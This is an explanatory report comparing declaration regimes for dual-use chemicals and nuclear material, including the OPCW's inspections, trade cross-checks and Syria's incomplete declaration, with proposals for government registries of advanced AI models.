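# Declaration regimes for dual-use materials and facilities as precedents for AI model registries

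## Self-declaration and the problem of undeclared activity

A declaration regime requires those who hold certain materials, or carry out certain activities, to report them to an authority. Governments favour such regimes for dual-use items, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, because a ban would end the legitimate uses too. The duty to report usually starts at a declaration threshold, a set quantity or size. Under REACH, the European Union's regulation on chemicals, a company must register a substance if it makes or imports more than one tonne of it a year. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) cites REACH as a precedent for a government database in which developers would have to register their most advanced AI models.

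The weakness of self-declaration is that the authority works from a list written by the people it regulates, so anyone who stays off the list may never be inspected. Undeclared activity here means activity that the rules required someone to report but nobody did. It was a problem for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the US Federal Select Agent Program for dangerous pathogens and toxins, clinical trial registration and a now-lapsed US chemical security programme years before anyone proposed registering AI models.

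### Registration, notification and licensing

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) defines registration as a requirement that a government agency know about a person, property or product before it can legally take part in a jurisdiction. Doctors, cars, pesticides and securities offerings are all registered. The agency keeps a record of each, which it can look up and, in many trades, remove.

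Notification requires only that a person tell the authority that something has happened or is about to happen, after which they may carry on. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies tell the government about the largest training runs before starting them. Under licensing, nobody may begin until the authority agrees. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes licensing as legal clearance to develop, produce and market a product, as in US rules for drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha and colleagues (2024) use "disclosure" only for giving information to the public, as distinct from registration, which gives it to the government.

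Licensing is much harder for a state to set up than registration. A registration office can open with a form and a database, but licensing needs a dedicated agency and clear eligibility criteria or standards for testing products before sale. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* says this would take months, if not years.

An existing scheme's name does not reliably show which duty it imposes. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares the Chinese and British algorithm registers and finds that they differ greatly. Chinese regulators review a company's filing before the company may launch a public AI service, so the register works much like a licence. Some Chinese app stores also reject new apps that lack a registration number, which makes the stores gatekeepers, meaning bodies that can refuse a needed approval or service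 to those who have not registered. In Britain, government departments describe their own tools, nobody reviews the descriptions, and a missing entry has no formal consequence.

### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the rules require. If a firm reports that its warehouse holds three tonnes of a chemical, and it does, the declaration is correct. But it is incomplete if the firm left out a second warehouse that the rules required it to declare.

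A routine inspection is a visit to a declared site to check its declaration, made without any suspicion of wrongdoing. Inspectors weigh, count and sample materials, then compare the results with the firm's figures. This is a good test of whether the declaration is correct, but it does little to show whether it is complete, because inspectors visit only the sites listed and a warehouse left off the list goes uninspected. They may still find that a declared plant makes something it did not report, or see delivery notes to an address they do not know.

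The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Until the early 1990s, it concentrated on the material and sites that states had declared. Then material and activities came to light at undeclared locations in several states with full inspection agreements, most famously in Iraq in 1991. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the agency responded in 1993 with a programme to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. The programme led in 1997 to the model Additional Protocol, a further agreement under which a state gives inspectors more information and access to more places. In a 2013 report to its governing board, the IAEA restated that it has both the right and the obligation to verify correctness and completeness together.

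Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports the IAEA's findings for 137 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. The agency has not accused those 61 states of anything, but their results show that confirming a declaration is complete takes longer than confirming what it lists, even for an agency with its own inspectors and treaty rights of access.

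Testing whether a declaration is complete requires methods that do not start from the declaration. One is the challenge inspection, in which a member state that suspects another of a breach requests a visit to any site, declared or not. Another is to cross-check the declaration against records kept by someone else, such as a trading partner or another agency. A third is to use tips from employees.

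### What an AI model registry would ask for

An AI model registry is a government database in which developers must enter AI models that meet set criteria. Engineers also use the phrase for a company's private catalogue of its own trained models, but the research group Convergence Analysis (2024) notes that this is a separate subject.

The idea of registering AI models dates from July 2023, when Gillian Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly suggested that developers register any model somewhat larger than GPT-4, then the largest available. Hadfield explains that this threshold marked the limit of the state's knowledge and was not an estimate of where danger began. Elliot McKernon, Gwyn Glasser, Deric Cheng and Hadfield worked out the details in *AI Model Registries* the following year.

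Under their proposal the developer files, and must do so as a legal entity that the authority can identify. Their example thresholds, which they chose so as to exclude every model released before January 2024, would catch a model that meets any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations;
- it learned from at least 10^14 tokens, the small pieces into which developers cut text and other data;
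- it uses at least 10^12 active parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model that come into play when it runs;
- its training took at least 10^23 operations, and it either learned mainly from data on a high-risk field such as biological weapons or cyber-attacks, or has proved able to make work in such a field easier.

The first of these measures is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). AI notification laws usually base their thresholds on it because it roughly indicates what a model can do and developers can calculate it from their hardware and the length of the run.

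McKernon and colleagues expected to keep revising these thresholds. They cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability was halving every eight or nine months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need between a sixth and an eighth of that in two years, and would fall below the threshold without anyone hiding anything.

The filing mostly contains information that the developer already has. It covers the company's name and contact details, the model's size, training compute, the amount and types of training data, an outline of the design, the hardware, the security measures, and whether outsiders can download the model. The developer also reports the results of any safety tests it chose to run and describes how it monitors the model after release, but it does not have to pass any test or meet any standard. The proposal deliberately excludes licensing.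 Entries are confidential, though anyone can check whether a particular model is registered.

Under the proposal by McKernon and colleagues, developers would file before giving the public access to a model, then confirm or update the entry twice a year. This timing leaves a large gap, because a model that a company uses only internally never triggers the duty to file. Such a model lies outside the regime, so it does not count as undeclared activity. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm before release, through theft or through loss of control during testing. They leave earlier registration to the long term because, they argue, early filings would be less reliable and would burden developers with paperwork for models that never reach the public.

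For correctness, the proposal requires a developer's figure for training compute to be within 10% of an independent assessment, and its figure for training data to be within 5% of the true value. For completeness, it relies on incentives. Developers who fail to register would pay fines in proportion to their turnover, but the main pressure would come from business customers, who would also be fined if they did not check that the models they use are registered.

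### When hiding pays

Developers do have reasons to stay away. McKernon and colleagues name two: reporting takes time, and an entry may invite further regulation. The usual way to weigh such reasons against the risk of getting caught comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break a rule when they expect to do better by it than by using their time and resources in some other way. Let *Y* be what the offender gains, *f* the punishment in money terms, *p* the probability of conviction, and *U* the value the offender puts on a sum of money. The expected value of the offence is then

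*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*).

For someone who cares only about the average monetary outcome, this reduces to *Y* − *pf*, so concealment is profitable when the gain exceeds the chance of detection times the penalty.

Say a developer saves $5 million by not registering and runs a 10% risk of detection. The expected penalty outweighs the gain only if the fine exceeds $50 million (or $45 million if the authority also takes back the $5 million). With a 1% risk the fine would have to exceed $500 million, and with a 50% risk only $10 million. The relevant risk is that of being both detected and fined. If the authority fines only half of the offenders it finds, the 10% becomes 5% and the break-even fine doubles to $100 million.

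An authority can raise either the chance of detection or the fine, and raising the fine looks cheaper than hiring inspectors. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy combines a tiny chance of conviction with an enormous penalty. He also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems too harsh. Fines on companies are limited too. European data protection law, which McKernon and colleagues use as a model, allows fines of up to 4% of annual turnover, so a company would need a turnover of at least $1.25 billion to face a $50 million fine. On paper, at least, a smaller developer in the example above would gain by hiding its activity.

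Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly think the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. In his model, this holds only for offenders who enjoy risk, and it is unknown whether company boards do.

The simple formula omits several things that affect compliance. A company that gets caught may lose its reputation, and with it customers worth far more than the fine. It may also lose access to something it needs. Under the registry proposal, an unregistered developer could not lawfully sell to businesses, and Hadfield adds that the authority could halt the use of a dangerous model by suspending its registration. Managers may go to prison, which a calculation about company fines leaves out. Becker's own model includes prison by converting a sentence into money, as lost earnings plus the value the prisoner puts on freedom. Some people have never heard of the rule,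 so a larger fine would not change their behavior, but a letter telling them about it might.

Evidence on whether a duty to disclose works without enforcement is mixed. Guha and colleagues cite research on accounting rules in which mandatory disclosure brought benefits mainly where governments also stepped up enforcement. They also cite a hedge fund study that found benefits among sophisticated investors without increased enforcement. The British algorithm register had fewer than ten entries in 2022, when filing was voluntary. According to Pi and colleagues, it had roughly eighty by 2025, after filing became compulsory for central government in February 2024 with no penalty attached. The duty probably prompted some departments to file, although they may also have had more tools to report by then, and the register cannot show how many tools are missing.

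### Adding up the chances of detection

Most regimes have several ways to detect undeclared activity. Suppose that a routine inspection has a 20% chance of exposing a given activity, a cross-check 30% and a tip from an employee 10%. If these routes are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.504, so the combined chance of detection is about 50%. (Adding the three gives 60%, which counts cases that more than one route would catch more than once.) For the developer with $5 million at stake, the break-even fine drops to about $10 million, so several moderately effective routes can deter concealment better than a very large fine.

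Detection routes are independent only if the failure of one does not change the chance that the others fail, which is rarely the case. A firm that keeps false books deceives the inspector and also spoils the cross-check. Tips can make two routes succeed together, since an employee's report often prompts an inspection. With the same three figures, the combined chance of detection could be as low as 30%, if the cross-check catches everything the other two would, or as high as 60%, if no two routes catch the same case.

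Repeated use of a single method has the same problem. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether a data centre's electricity use reveals a concealed training run. The method examines five-minute windows and detects some disguised runs in only 8% to 20% of them. If the windows were independent, a detection rate of 8% would give a 63% chance of at least one detection in an hour. But in these tests the rhythm of a run and the background noise stay the same all day, so a run that is hard to detect in one window tends to be hard to detect in the next. For 25 runs, the evidence did not build up on average, and the test would have missed them however long it ran.

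No one knows how likely a whole detection system is to find undeclared activity, because an authority cannot count the sites it has missed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which examines how states could police an agreement on AI, recommends whistleblower programmes to complement other methods, but concedes that the combined reach of intelligence agencies is hard to estimate from public information. The IAEA calls the deterrent effect of its own inspections "essentially non-quantifiable".

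The older regimes therefore cannot supply a figure for *p*, but they do have a record of particular cases. For each case, we can ask how undeclared activity came to light and what made people declare.

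## Chemical industry declarations and routine inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention has relied on declarations from civilian industry since it came into force in 1997. Its 193 member states may not develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, but they may make toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes. Many ingredients of chemical weapons are also ordinary industrial goods. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is used in inks and dyes and can be converted into mustard gas in one chemical step. The treaty therefore requires each state to declare its relevant chemical plants every year and to admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

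Industry now takes up most of the inspectors' routine work. The United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in July 2023. In 2024, the OPCW carried out 229 inspections, 200 of them at industrial facilities (OPCW, 2025).

### Three schedules and one very large class

The treaty lists the chemicals of greatest concern in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve and blister agents such as sarin and mustard gas, which have very few peaceful uses. A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Schedule 2 consists mostly of precursors (ingredients for making weapons) that industry uses in moderate amounts. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry often makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War weapon that manufacturers now use to make plastics.

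Declaration duties get lighter from Schedule 1 to Schedule 3. States declare almost everything that happens to a Schedule 1 chemical, including its storage. For Schedule 2 they declare production, processing, consumption and trade, and for Schedule 3 only production and trade, so a factory that buys phosgene from a domestic supplier and uses it all has nothing to declare.

The treaty also covers a much larger class of chemicals outside its schedules, called discrete organic chemicals, which includes all carbon compounds except carbon oxides, carbon sulphides and metal carbonates. The regime applies to a plant if it makes more than 200 tonnes of such chemicals a year, or more than 30 tonnes of any one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. The second threshold is lower because nerve agents contain phosphorus, many also contain fluorine or sulphur, and a plant that already handles these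 elements would be easier to convert to weapons production.

The table lists the declaration thresholds and the OPCW's counts of sites. The weights for Schedules 2 and 3 come from the OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form*, which it wrote for national officials.

| Class of chemical | Yearly quantity that triggers a declaration | Declarable sites, end of 2024 | Sites open to routine inspection | Inspections in 2024 |
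|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | special rules, under a national ceiling of 1 tonne | 28 | 28 | 11 (39%) |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 457 | 229 | 42 (18%) |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 400 | 374 | 10 (3%) |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in all, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 (3%) |
| Total | | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 (4%) |

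Some declared sites, including half of those in Schedule 2, are too small for routine inspection. Companies do not have to declare mixtures containing 30% or less of a Schedule 3 chemical, or of the less dangerous kind of Schedule 2 chemical, however much they ship.

### One declaration, from plant to inspectorate

Suppose a British company made 250 tonnes of an organic solvent in 2024. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires the company to give the government any information it requests, so early in 2025 the company enters its figures in a secure online database run by the UK National Authority, a small unit in the energy ministry. The treaty requires each member state to have such an authority to deal with the OPCW.

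About 350 organisations report to the authority each year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The authority combined their figures into Britain's national declaration for 2024 and sent it to the OPCW over a secure link on 18 March 2025, 13 days before the treaty's deadline of 90 days after the end of the year. For scheduled chemicals, states also declare the activities they expect in the coming year, 60 to 90 days before it begins.

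In 2025, 66 organisations in Britain declared organic chemical production, down from 153 in 1998. Nine declared Schedule 2 activities, one declared Schedule 1 activities and none declared Schedule 3 production. Another 253 returns came from organisations that handle Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals in quantities below the declaration threshold. Britain sets no minimum quantity for reporting these chemicals, and passes the small amounts on to the OPCW as a national total. This creates paperwork for firms of little interest to inspectors, but officials already know about a firm if it later exceeds the threshold.

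A chemical company deals with the OPCW only if inspectors visit, because the state makes the declaration. An entry can therefore go missing if the company doesn't tell its government or if the government doesn't tell the OPCW. The OPCW can detect the second failure much more easily.

States often file their declarations late. According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 66 states with something to declare reported their 2025 activities by the deadline of 31 March 2026. Six more reported on time that they had nothing to declare, which the treaty does not require. The figures for 2024 activities are more complete because states have had another year to file. They show that 90 states declared activities, 21 of them late. Belgium missed the deadline by one day, and Kuwait filed almost a year late, on 30 March 2026.

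According to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025), the number of states filing late peaked at 48 for 2003 activities, fell to 8 for 2018 and rose to 20 for 2023. The OPCW responds with reminders, training courses and talks at regional meetings. Its governing council also asks states that expect trouble filing to tell it in advance, and three did so before the 2026 deadline.

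### What routine inspectors check

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which collects US declarations, lists four aims of an industry inspection in *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, its guidance page for companies. Inspectors check that the declaration is accurate, that the plant's activities are commercial, that nobody has diverted scheduled chemicals to other uses, and that the site contains no Schedule 1 chemicals unless it has declared some.

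The search for Schedule 1 chemicals tests whether declarations are complete, but only within declared sites. Inspectors rarely use their best tool, sampling and chemical analysis, which was part of only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024. Visits were also fairly short. An average inspection took about eight inspector-days at an organic chemical plant, equivalent to four people for two days, and 18 inspector-days at a Schedule 2 site.

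Britain had five routine inspections in 2025, none of which left an unresolved issue. Two were at the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down, which holds the country's declared Schedule 1 facility and a store of old chemical weapons. The other three were at organic chemical plants, about one for every 22 organisations that had declared such production. This rate varies from year to year (inspectors visited six organic chemical plants in 2024, when 69 organisations declared), but is usually higher than the world average. At its 2024 pace, the OPCW would need 32 years to visit every organic chemical plant open to inspection worldwide once.

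The OPCW has also cut back on industry inspections. It carried out 241 a year from 2015 to 2019, about 80 in each of the first two pandemic years, and 200 in 2024. It chooses Schedule 3 and organic chemical sites partly at random, with lower odds for those it has already inspected.

OPCW inspectors carried out 200 inspections in 2024 and reported no "uncertainties", the organisation's term for open doubts about compliance. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. These results suggest that declarations are often incomplete, but that the omissions seldom conceal anything an inspection would expose.

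In 2024, errors in declarations led inspectors to make three trips to organic chemical plants that were not subject to inspection. People who misread the rules this way can presumably also make the opposite mistake and omit a plant that should be declared.

### Comparing exporters' figures with importers'

The OPCW's main cross-check uses international trade. Each shipment of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical between member states has an exporter and an importer, who report to different governments. Each government adds up its companies' trade by chemical and partner country and declares the yearly totals. The OPCW compares the exporting state's figure with the importing state's. If the two differ by more than the declaration threshold for that chemical, the OPCW records a transfer discrepancy and writes to the states concerned. Officials in those states check their records, choose a cause from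 a standard list and, where needed, send corrected figures.

In an example from the OPCW's guidance, State A declares that it exported 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to State B, but State B declares imports of only 20 tonnes. The gap of 35 tonnes exceeds the 30-tonne threshold, so the OPCW asks about it. State A then finds that 20 of its 55 tonnes were a different Schedule 3 chemical. This correction reduces its exports of the first chemical to 35 tonnes and the gap to 15 tonnes. The gap is now below the threshold, so the OPCW no longer treats it as a discrepancy, although nobody has explained the remaining 15 tonnes.

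The correction also requires State A to amend its declaration for the other chemical. State A had recorded only 11 tonnes of exports of that chemical and had declared them simply as less than 30 tonnes, but the misidentified 20 tonnes bring the total to 31, which is above the threshold. In this example, the importer's record allows a question about one chemical to reveal a declarable quantity of another.

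Many mismatches have innocent causes. The OPCW says that drafting errors are among the most frequent, such as mistyping a number, entering kilograms as tonnes or litres as kilograms, or reading "1,500 tonnes" as one and a half tonnes because some countries use a comma as the decimal point. Someone may count the full weight of a mixture instead of the weight of the scheduled chemical in it. If a cargo leaves in December and arrives in January, one state counts it in the old year and the other in the new, so a single shipment creates two discrepancies. An exporter may name a country that the goods merely passed through. Governments may also be unaware of shipments through their own free ports.

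National rules also cause problems because some governments ask companies to report every shipment and others only large ones. If several companies in one country each export less than a tonne of a Schedule 2 chemical with a one-tonne threshold, a government that ignores small exporters will declare too little, even though every company has obeyed national law. In one of the OPCW's examples, the exporting state therefore declares 1.2 tonnes while the importing state declares 2.6.

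Most large transfers fail the check because so many things can go wrong. States' declarations for 2023 covered 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, of which 807 were above the threshold. The exporting and importing states' figures disagreed for 567 of these (70%), involving 89 states. The rate was almost the same for 2019, at 71% (581 of 817 transfers), according to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022).

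The OPCW reports that it follows up with states to resolve the mismatches, but its annual report for 2024 does not give the number resolved. That number would be hard to interpret anyway, because one of the standard replies is "not identified", which means that a state has checked its data and found no error. If both states give that reply, the mismatch remains even though both have confirmed their figures.

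Records for Schedule 1 chemicals match far better than those for Schedules 2 and 3. The sending and receiving states both reported 28 of the 29 transfers declared for 2023, and only the receiving state reported the other. These transfers are rare, and states must notify the OPCW of each one in advance, so it can compare the records one transfer at a time. For Schedules 2 and 3, the OPCW compares yearly totals that each government has compiled from many companies under its own rules. This suggests that cross-checks work best when both parties report the same event, in the same units, at about the same time.

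A 70% mismatch rate makes the check a poor way to detect concealment. If five of the 567 discrepancies concealed an undeclared plant, officials would have to investigate, on average, more than a hundred harmless ones to find each of the five. Someone hiding a shipment could also expect officials to mistake the discrepancy for another typing error.

The check also has gaps that better paperwork would not fix. It cannot detect a chemical that a company makes and uses within one country, or a shipment that neither side declares. It does not cover trade in unscheduled organic chemicals, whose producers account for 84% of declarable sites, and the treaty has no equivalent source of outside records for those plants.

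### Plants that should have declared

The OPCW can identify missing declarations by checking those from the year before. In 2024 it found that eight states had declared activities for 2022 but sent nothing for 2023, and it asked them whether those activities were still declarable. Because this method depends on an earlier declaration, it can't detect a plant that has never been declared.

A trading partner's figures can also reveal trade that a state failed to declare. "Lack of declaration" is another standard cause of a mismatch, and a state that chooses it accepts that it must submit the missing declaration. A national authority that receives a query about such a mismatch can also ask customs officials which company handled the goods, and then ask the company why it did not report them.

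The OPCW's yearly industry figures cover states that declare late, mismatched transfers and inspections. They omit the number of plants that the OPCW or a national authority found missing from the declarations, so they don't show how often these methods succeed. The closest statistic covers plants already on the list. In 2024, states updated the entries for 99.5% of declarable organic chemical plants. This is good evidence that governments maintain their lists, but it doesn't show whether the lists were complete in the first place.

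Some plants may be missing from declarations because national law doesn't require their owners to report them. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) counts 118 states with full national rules for declaring organic chemical plants, 15 with partial rules and 60 that have reported none. Many of those 60 may have no large chemical industry, and only 80 states have declared any organic chemical plants. But the OPCW notes that some states with declarable facilities have yet to report the laws they need. In a country without a reporting rule, a company can leave its plant undeclared without breaking national law, although its government may be in breach of the treaty.

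### Penalties in national law

The treaty binds states, so the OPCW cannot fine a company. Each state must pass laws that bind the people and companies on its territory. Those laws must ban what the treaty bans, require reports on scheduled chemicals and set penalties.

By July 2025, 166 of the 193 member states had reported passing such legislation. In 130 of them it covered everything on the OPCW's basic list, which includes penalties, and in 36 it covered only part. The number of states with laws covering the whole list had risen from 107 in 2013. The other 27 member states had reported no law, though 25 of them had told the OPCW they were drafting one. Every member state except Somalia had set up a national authority.

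States report these figures themselves, in response to an OPCW questionnaire. In 2025, 136 states answered it, and for the others the OPCW generally carries forward the previous entry. Some governments reported less complete laws than they had reported the year before, apparently in part because officials had lost track of which laws existed. Only nine of the 27 states without a reported law replied.

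The US Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 makes it unlawful to wilfully refuse to submit a required report. Before adjustments for inflation, Congress set the civil penalty at up to $5,000 for each violation and up to $25,000 for obstructing an inspection. Anyone who knowingly commits either offence may also face up to a year in prison.

A $5,000 fine is a weak deterrent in Becker's model. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $500, which may well be less than a company spends preparing the declaration. If American companies declare because they fear punishment, the threat of prison and damage to their reputation probably matter more than the fine.

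Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous class, fall under stricter control. In Britain, anyone who wants to make, possess or use them needs a licence, with limited exemptions, and the government issued 11 such licences in 2025. By July 2025, 114 states had full rules for licensing plants that make these chemicals. In many countries, then, a company must get permission before making them as well as declare them, and it can lose that permission.

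### Compliance or weak detection

One explanation for the lack of serious findings is that most companies comply because complying places little burden on them. A declared plant can keep making its legal products without asking for permission, unless they are Schedule 1 chemicals, and inspectors are unlikely to visit it in any given year. A company that makes solvents also has less reason than an AI developer to fear that reporting will invite further regulation, since the treaty's demands on it are already settled.

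Companies seem to prefer fewer inspections. The Bureau of Industry and Security lets organic chemical plants report by mid-December that their output will stay at or below 200 tonnes for the year. Plants that do so avoid a possible inspection in the first three months of the next year, when the OPCW would otherwise be working from an out-of-date list. This is lawful, but offering the option shows that the agency expects companies to want to avoid inspections.

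The inspection results give some support to the case for compliance. If about 2% of the organic chemical plants open to inspection had a serious problem, a random sample of 137 would include none of them about one time in 16. A clean result therefore makes a rate much above 2% unlikely, though even 2% would mean roughly 90 plants. The calculation assumes that the OPCW chose the plants at random, which is only partly true, and that inspectors would recognise a problem during a short visit, usually without taking chemical samples.

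Routine inspections reach only declared plants, so none of this applies to undeclared ones. The trade cross-check cannot reliably find those plants either, as long as most of the transfers it tests fail for harmless reasons. The small number of recorded violations is therefore fair evidence that declared plants comply, but it reveals almost nothing about how many plants are undeclared.

National authorities are better placed to find undeclared plants. They could compare the declarations with environmental permits, customs records or business registers, which companies complete for other reasons and which include plants unknown to the OPCW. A plant making more than 200 tonnes of chemicals a year is hard to keep out of such records. A government that finds an undeclared plant can then use its own law against the owner.

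Relying on a national authority to find an undeclared plant works only if the government wants to find it. When the state itself is hiding something, as Syria hid parts of its weapons programme, its national authority will not expose the omission. The treaty's remedy is the challenge inspection, and no member state requested one in 2024.

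## Syria's incomplete chemical weapons declaration

When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, its government declared a large stock of weapons but hid others. In 2014, inspectors began to doubt the declaration, but they did not find a large hidden cache until May 2026, after a new government had opened the country to them.

### Joining under threat of force

Syria's government first admitted to having chemical weapons in July 2012, during the country's civil war. On 21 August 2013, a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people by American and British estimates. President Obama threatened to ask Congress to authorise a limited strike. To prevent the strike, Russia, an ally of Syria's president Bashar al-Assad, urged Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Syria did so on 14 September. Six days later it declared 1,308 tonnes of chemical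 weapons, according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2020 article by Greengarden, a law student.

The UN Security Council then added its own demands in Resolution 2118, of 27 September 2013. Syria had to list all its chemical weapons and the places that made or stored them, open any site to inspectors and eliminate everything by mid-2014. If it failed to comply, the Council would impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which range from economic sanctions to military action.

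The threat brought quick results. The last of the declared stockpile left Syria in June 2014 for destruction abroad, and the OPCW has since verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared. But one inspector explained at the time that inspectors could verify the removal of only what the government had told them about.

### How inspectors found the gaps

The OPCW set up its Declaration Assessment Team in 2014 to resolve doubts about Syria's declaration. Unlike routine industry inspectors, the team had to judge a whole national programme. It compared the declaration with samples, documents and interviews with people who had worked in the programme, and checked whether the declared quantities were consistent.

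The OPCW (2024) reported that Syria had declared some chemical weapons whose fate inspectors could not verify, and had potentially left out significant amounts altogether. The first problem would arise if, for example, a government declared that it had made 100 tonnes of an ingredient for nerve agents, handed over 80 and said it had used the other 20 in tests years ago. Without records of the tests, inspectors could not tell whether the 20 tonnes were gone or in a warehouse.

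A sample can prove an omission more directly. If a laboratory finds traces of a warfare agent in a sample from a place where, according to the declaration, nobody handled it, the declaration must be wrong. But the traces don't show how much agent there was or where it went.

Syria amended its declaration several times under questioning. In October 2014, for example, the UN announced that Syria had disclosed four more facilities. Each amendment filled a gap, but a government that adds a site only after inspectors ask about it gives them reason to suspect it is hiding others.

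The team recorded each unexplained gap as an "outstanding issue" for Syria to answer. Since 2014, inspectors have reported 26 of these issues and resolved 7, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19, which involve potentially large quantities of warfare agents and munitions, were still open in September 2026.

Chemical attacks provided evidence that did not depend on Syria's cooperation. In March 2017, nearly three years after the declared chemicals had left the country, attackers used sarin twice in the town of Ltamenah. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany, 2026) explains that the OPCW's Executive Council, a governing body of 41 member states, later inferred from such use that the declaration had never covered the whole programme. Syria could also have made or bought new sarin after 2013,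 but it would have had to declare that too.

### The inspection that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention's stronger tool for such cases is the challenge inspection, which can reach undeclared sites. Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets any member state, but not the OPCW's staff, request one. The request must name the site, describe the suspected breach and include the information behind the suspicion. The accused state has no right to refuse, although it may shield sensitive papers and equipment unrelated to the treaty.

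The Executive Council can block a request only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, vote against it within 12 hours. They must consider it frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. An inspection therefore goes ahead if just 11 members decline to oppose it, and the requesting state counts as one of them if it sits on the council. The deadlines after a request are short:

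| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The council votes, if it wishes to block the request | Within 12 hours of receiving it |
| The OPCW passes the request to the accused state | At least 12 hours before inspectors arrive in the country |
| The accused state starts recording vehicles that leave the site | Within 12 hours of their arrival |
| The accused state accepts the proposed boundary of the site or offers another | Within 24 hours of their arrival |
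| Inspectors and the state negotiate at the alternative boundary | Up to 72 hours |

If the negotiations fail, the state's alternative boundary becomes final. The state could propose a much larger area than the accuser wanted, leaving inspectors with more buildings to search. It can also keep inspectors outside for about four days by disputing the boundary, and it may have roughly a day to move evidence before anyone has to record the traffic.

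No state appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection. None had done so by 2020, when Greengarden called for the first, and the OPCW recorded none in 2024. The Syrian government consented to the visits that led to the discoveries of 2025 and 2026. States have rehearsed the procedure, including in a trial in the United States in 2001. They also use requests for clarification, a milder step in the same article of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the accused state must answer within ten days. Benin, Chad and Mauritania sent such requests to Sudan in June 2025 after allegations that chemical weapons had been used there, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General* (2025).

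One explanation for the disuse is that a request may expose the accuser's intelligence sources. In 2000, the United States publicly accused Iran of holding several thousand tonnes of chemical agent but never asked for an inspection. Jonathan Tucker, an arms control specialist, suggested that American officials may have been reluctant to reveal how they knew.

Governments may also fear that inspectors will find nothing. The accused state would then present the result as proof of its innocence, and suspicion would be harder to revive. The state could also retaliate by requesting an inspection itself, or turn the inspectors away and leave other members to decide how to respond.

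States also disagree about whether the treaty requires consultations before an inspection request. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust all consultations first, while the European Union reads the treaty as encouraging them without requiring them. The text favours the EU's reading, because states "should, whenever possible" consult first, but "without prejudice" to their right to request an inspection. Tucker warned that the longer states went without requesting such an inspection, the more politically charged the first request would become.

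Secrecy explains the Syrian case less well, because victims and witnesses had posted thousands of videos of the attacks. Western governments may have seen less need for a challenge inspection because the OPCW was already investigating in other ways. It had a mission to establish whether attacks had occurred, and from 2016 the Executive Council ordered twice-yearly inspections at Barzah, a military research centre near Damascus. Neither gave inspectors the right to visit an undeclared site at 12 hours' notice.

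Greengarden argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018. After a chlorine attack in Douma killed about 43 people, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three Syrian sites, including 76 at Barzah. Greengarden reasons that if the three governments knew enough to target these sites, they could have given inspectors the coordinates.

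The OPCW had inspected Barzah twice in 2017 and found nothing that broke the treaty. But Syria had more than five weeks' warning before inspectors entered on 25 February. The OPCW had given notice on 19 January of an inspection planned for 29 January, and Syria asked for a delay on security grounds. When the inspectors did get in, they did not see every area. A challenge inspection would have cut the warning to about a day and allowed more extensive sampling and, if Syria agreed, an American observer.

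Greengarden also answers the usual objections. Several states could make the request together, so no single one would be the obvious target for retaliation. If inspectors found nothing, the treaty would let the accusers ask again.

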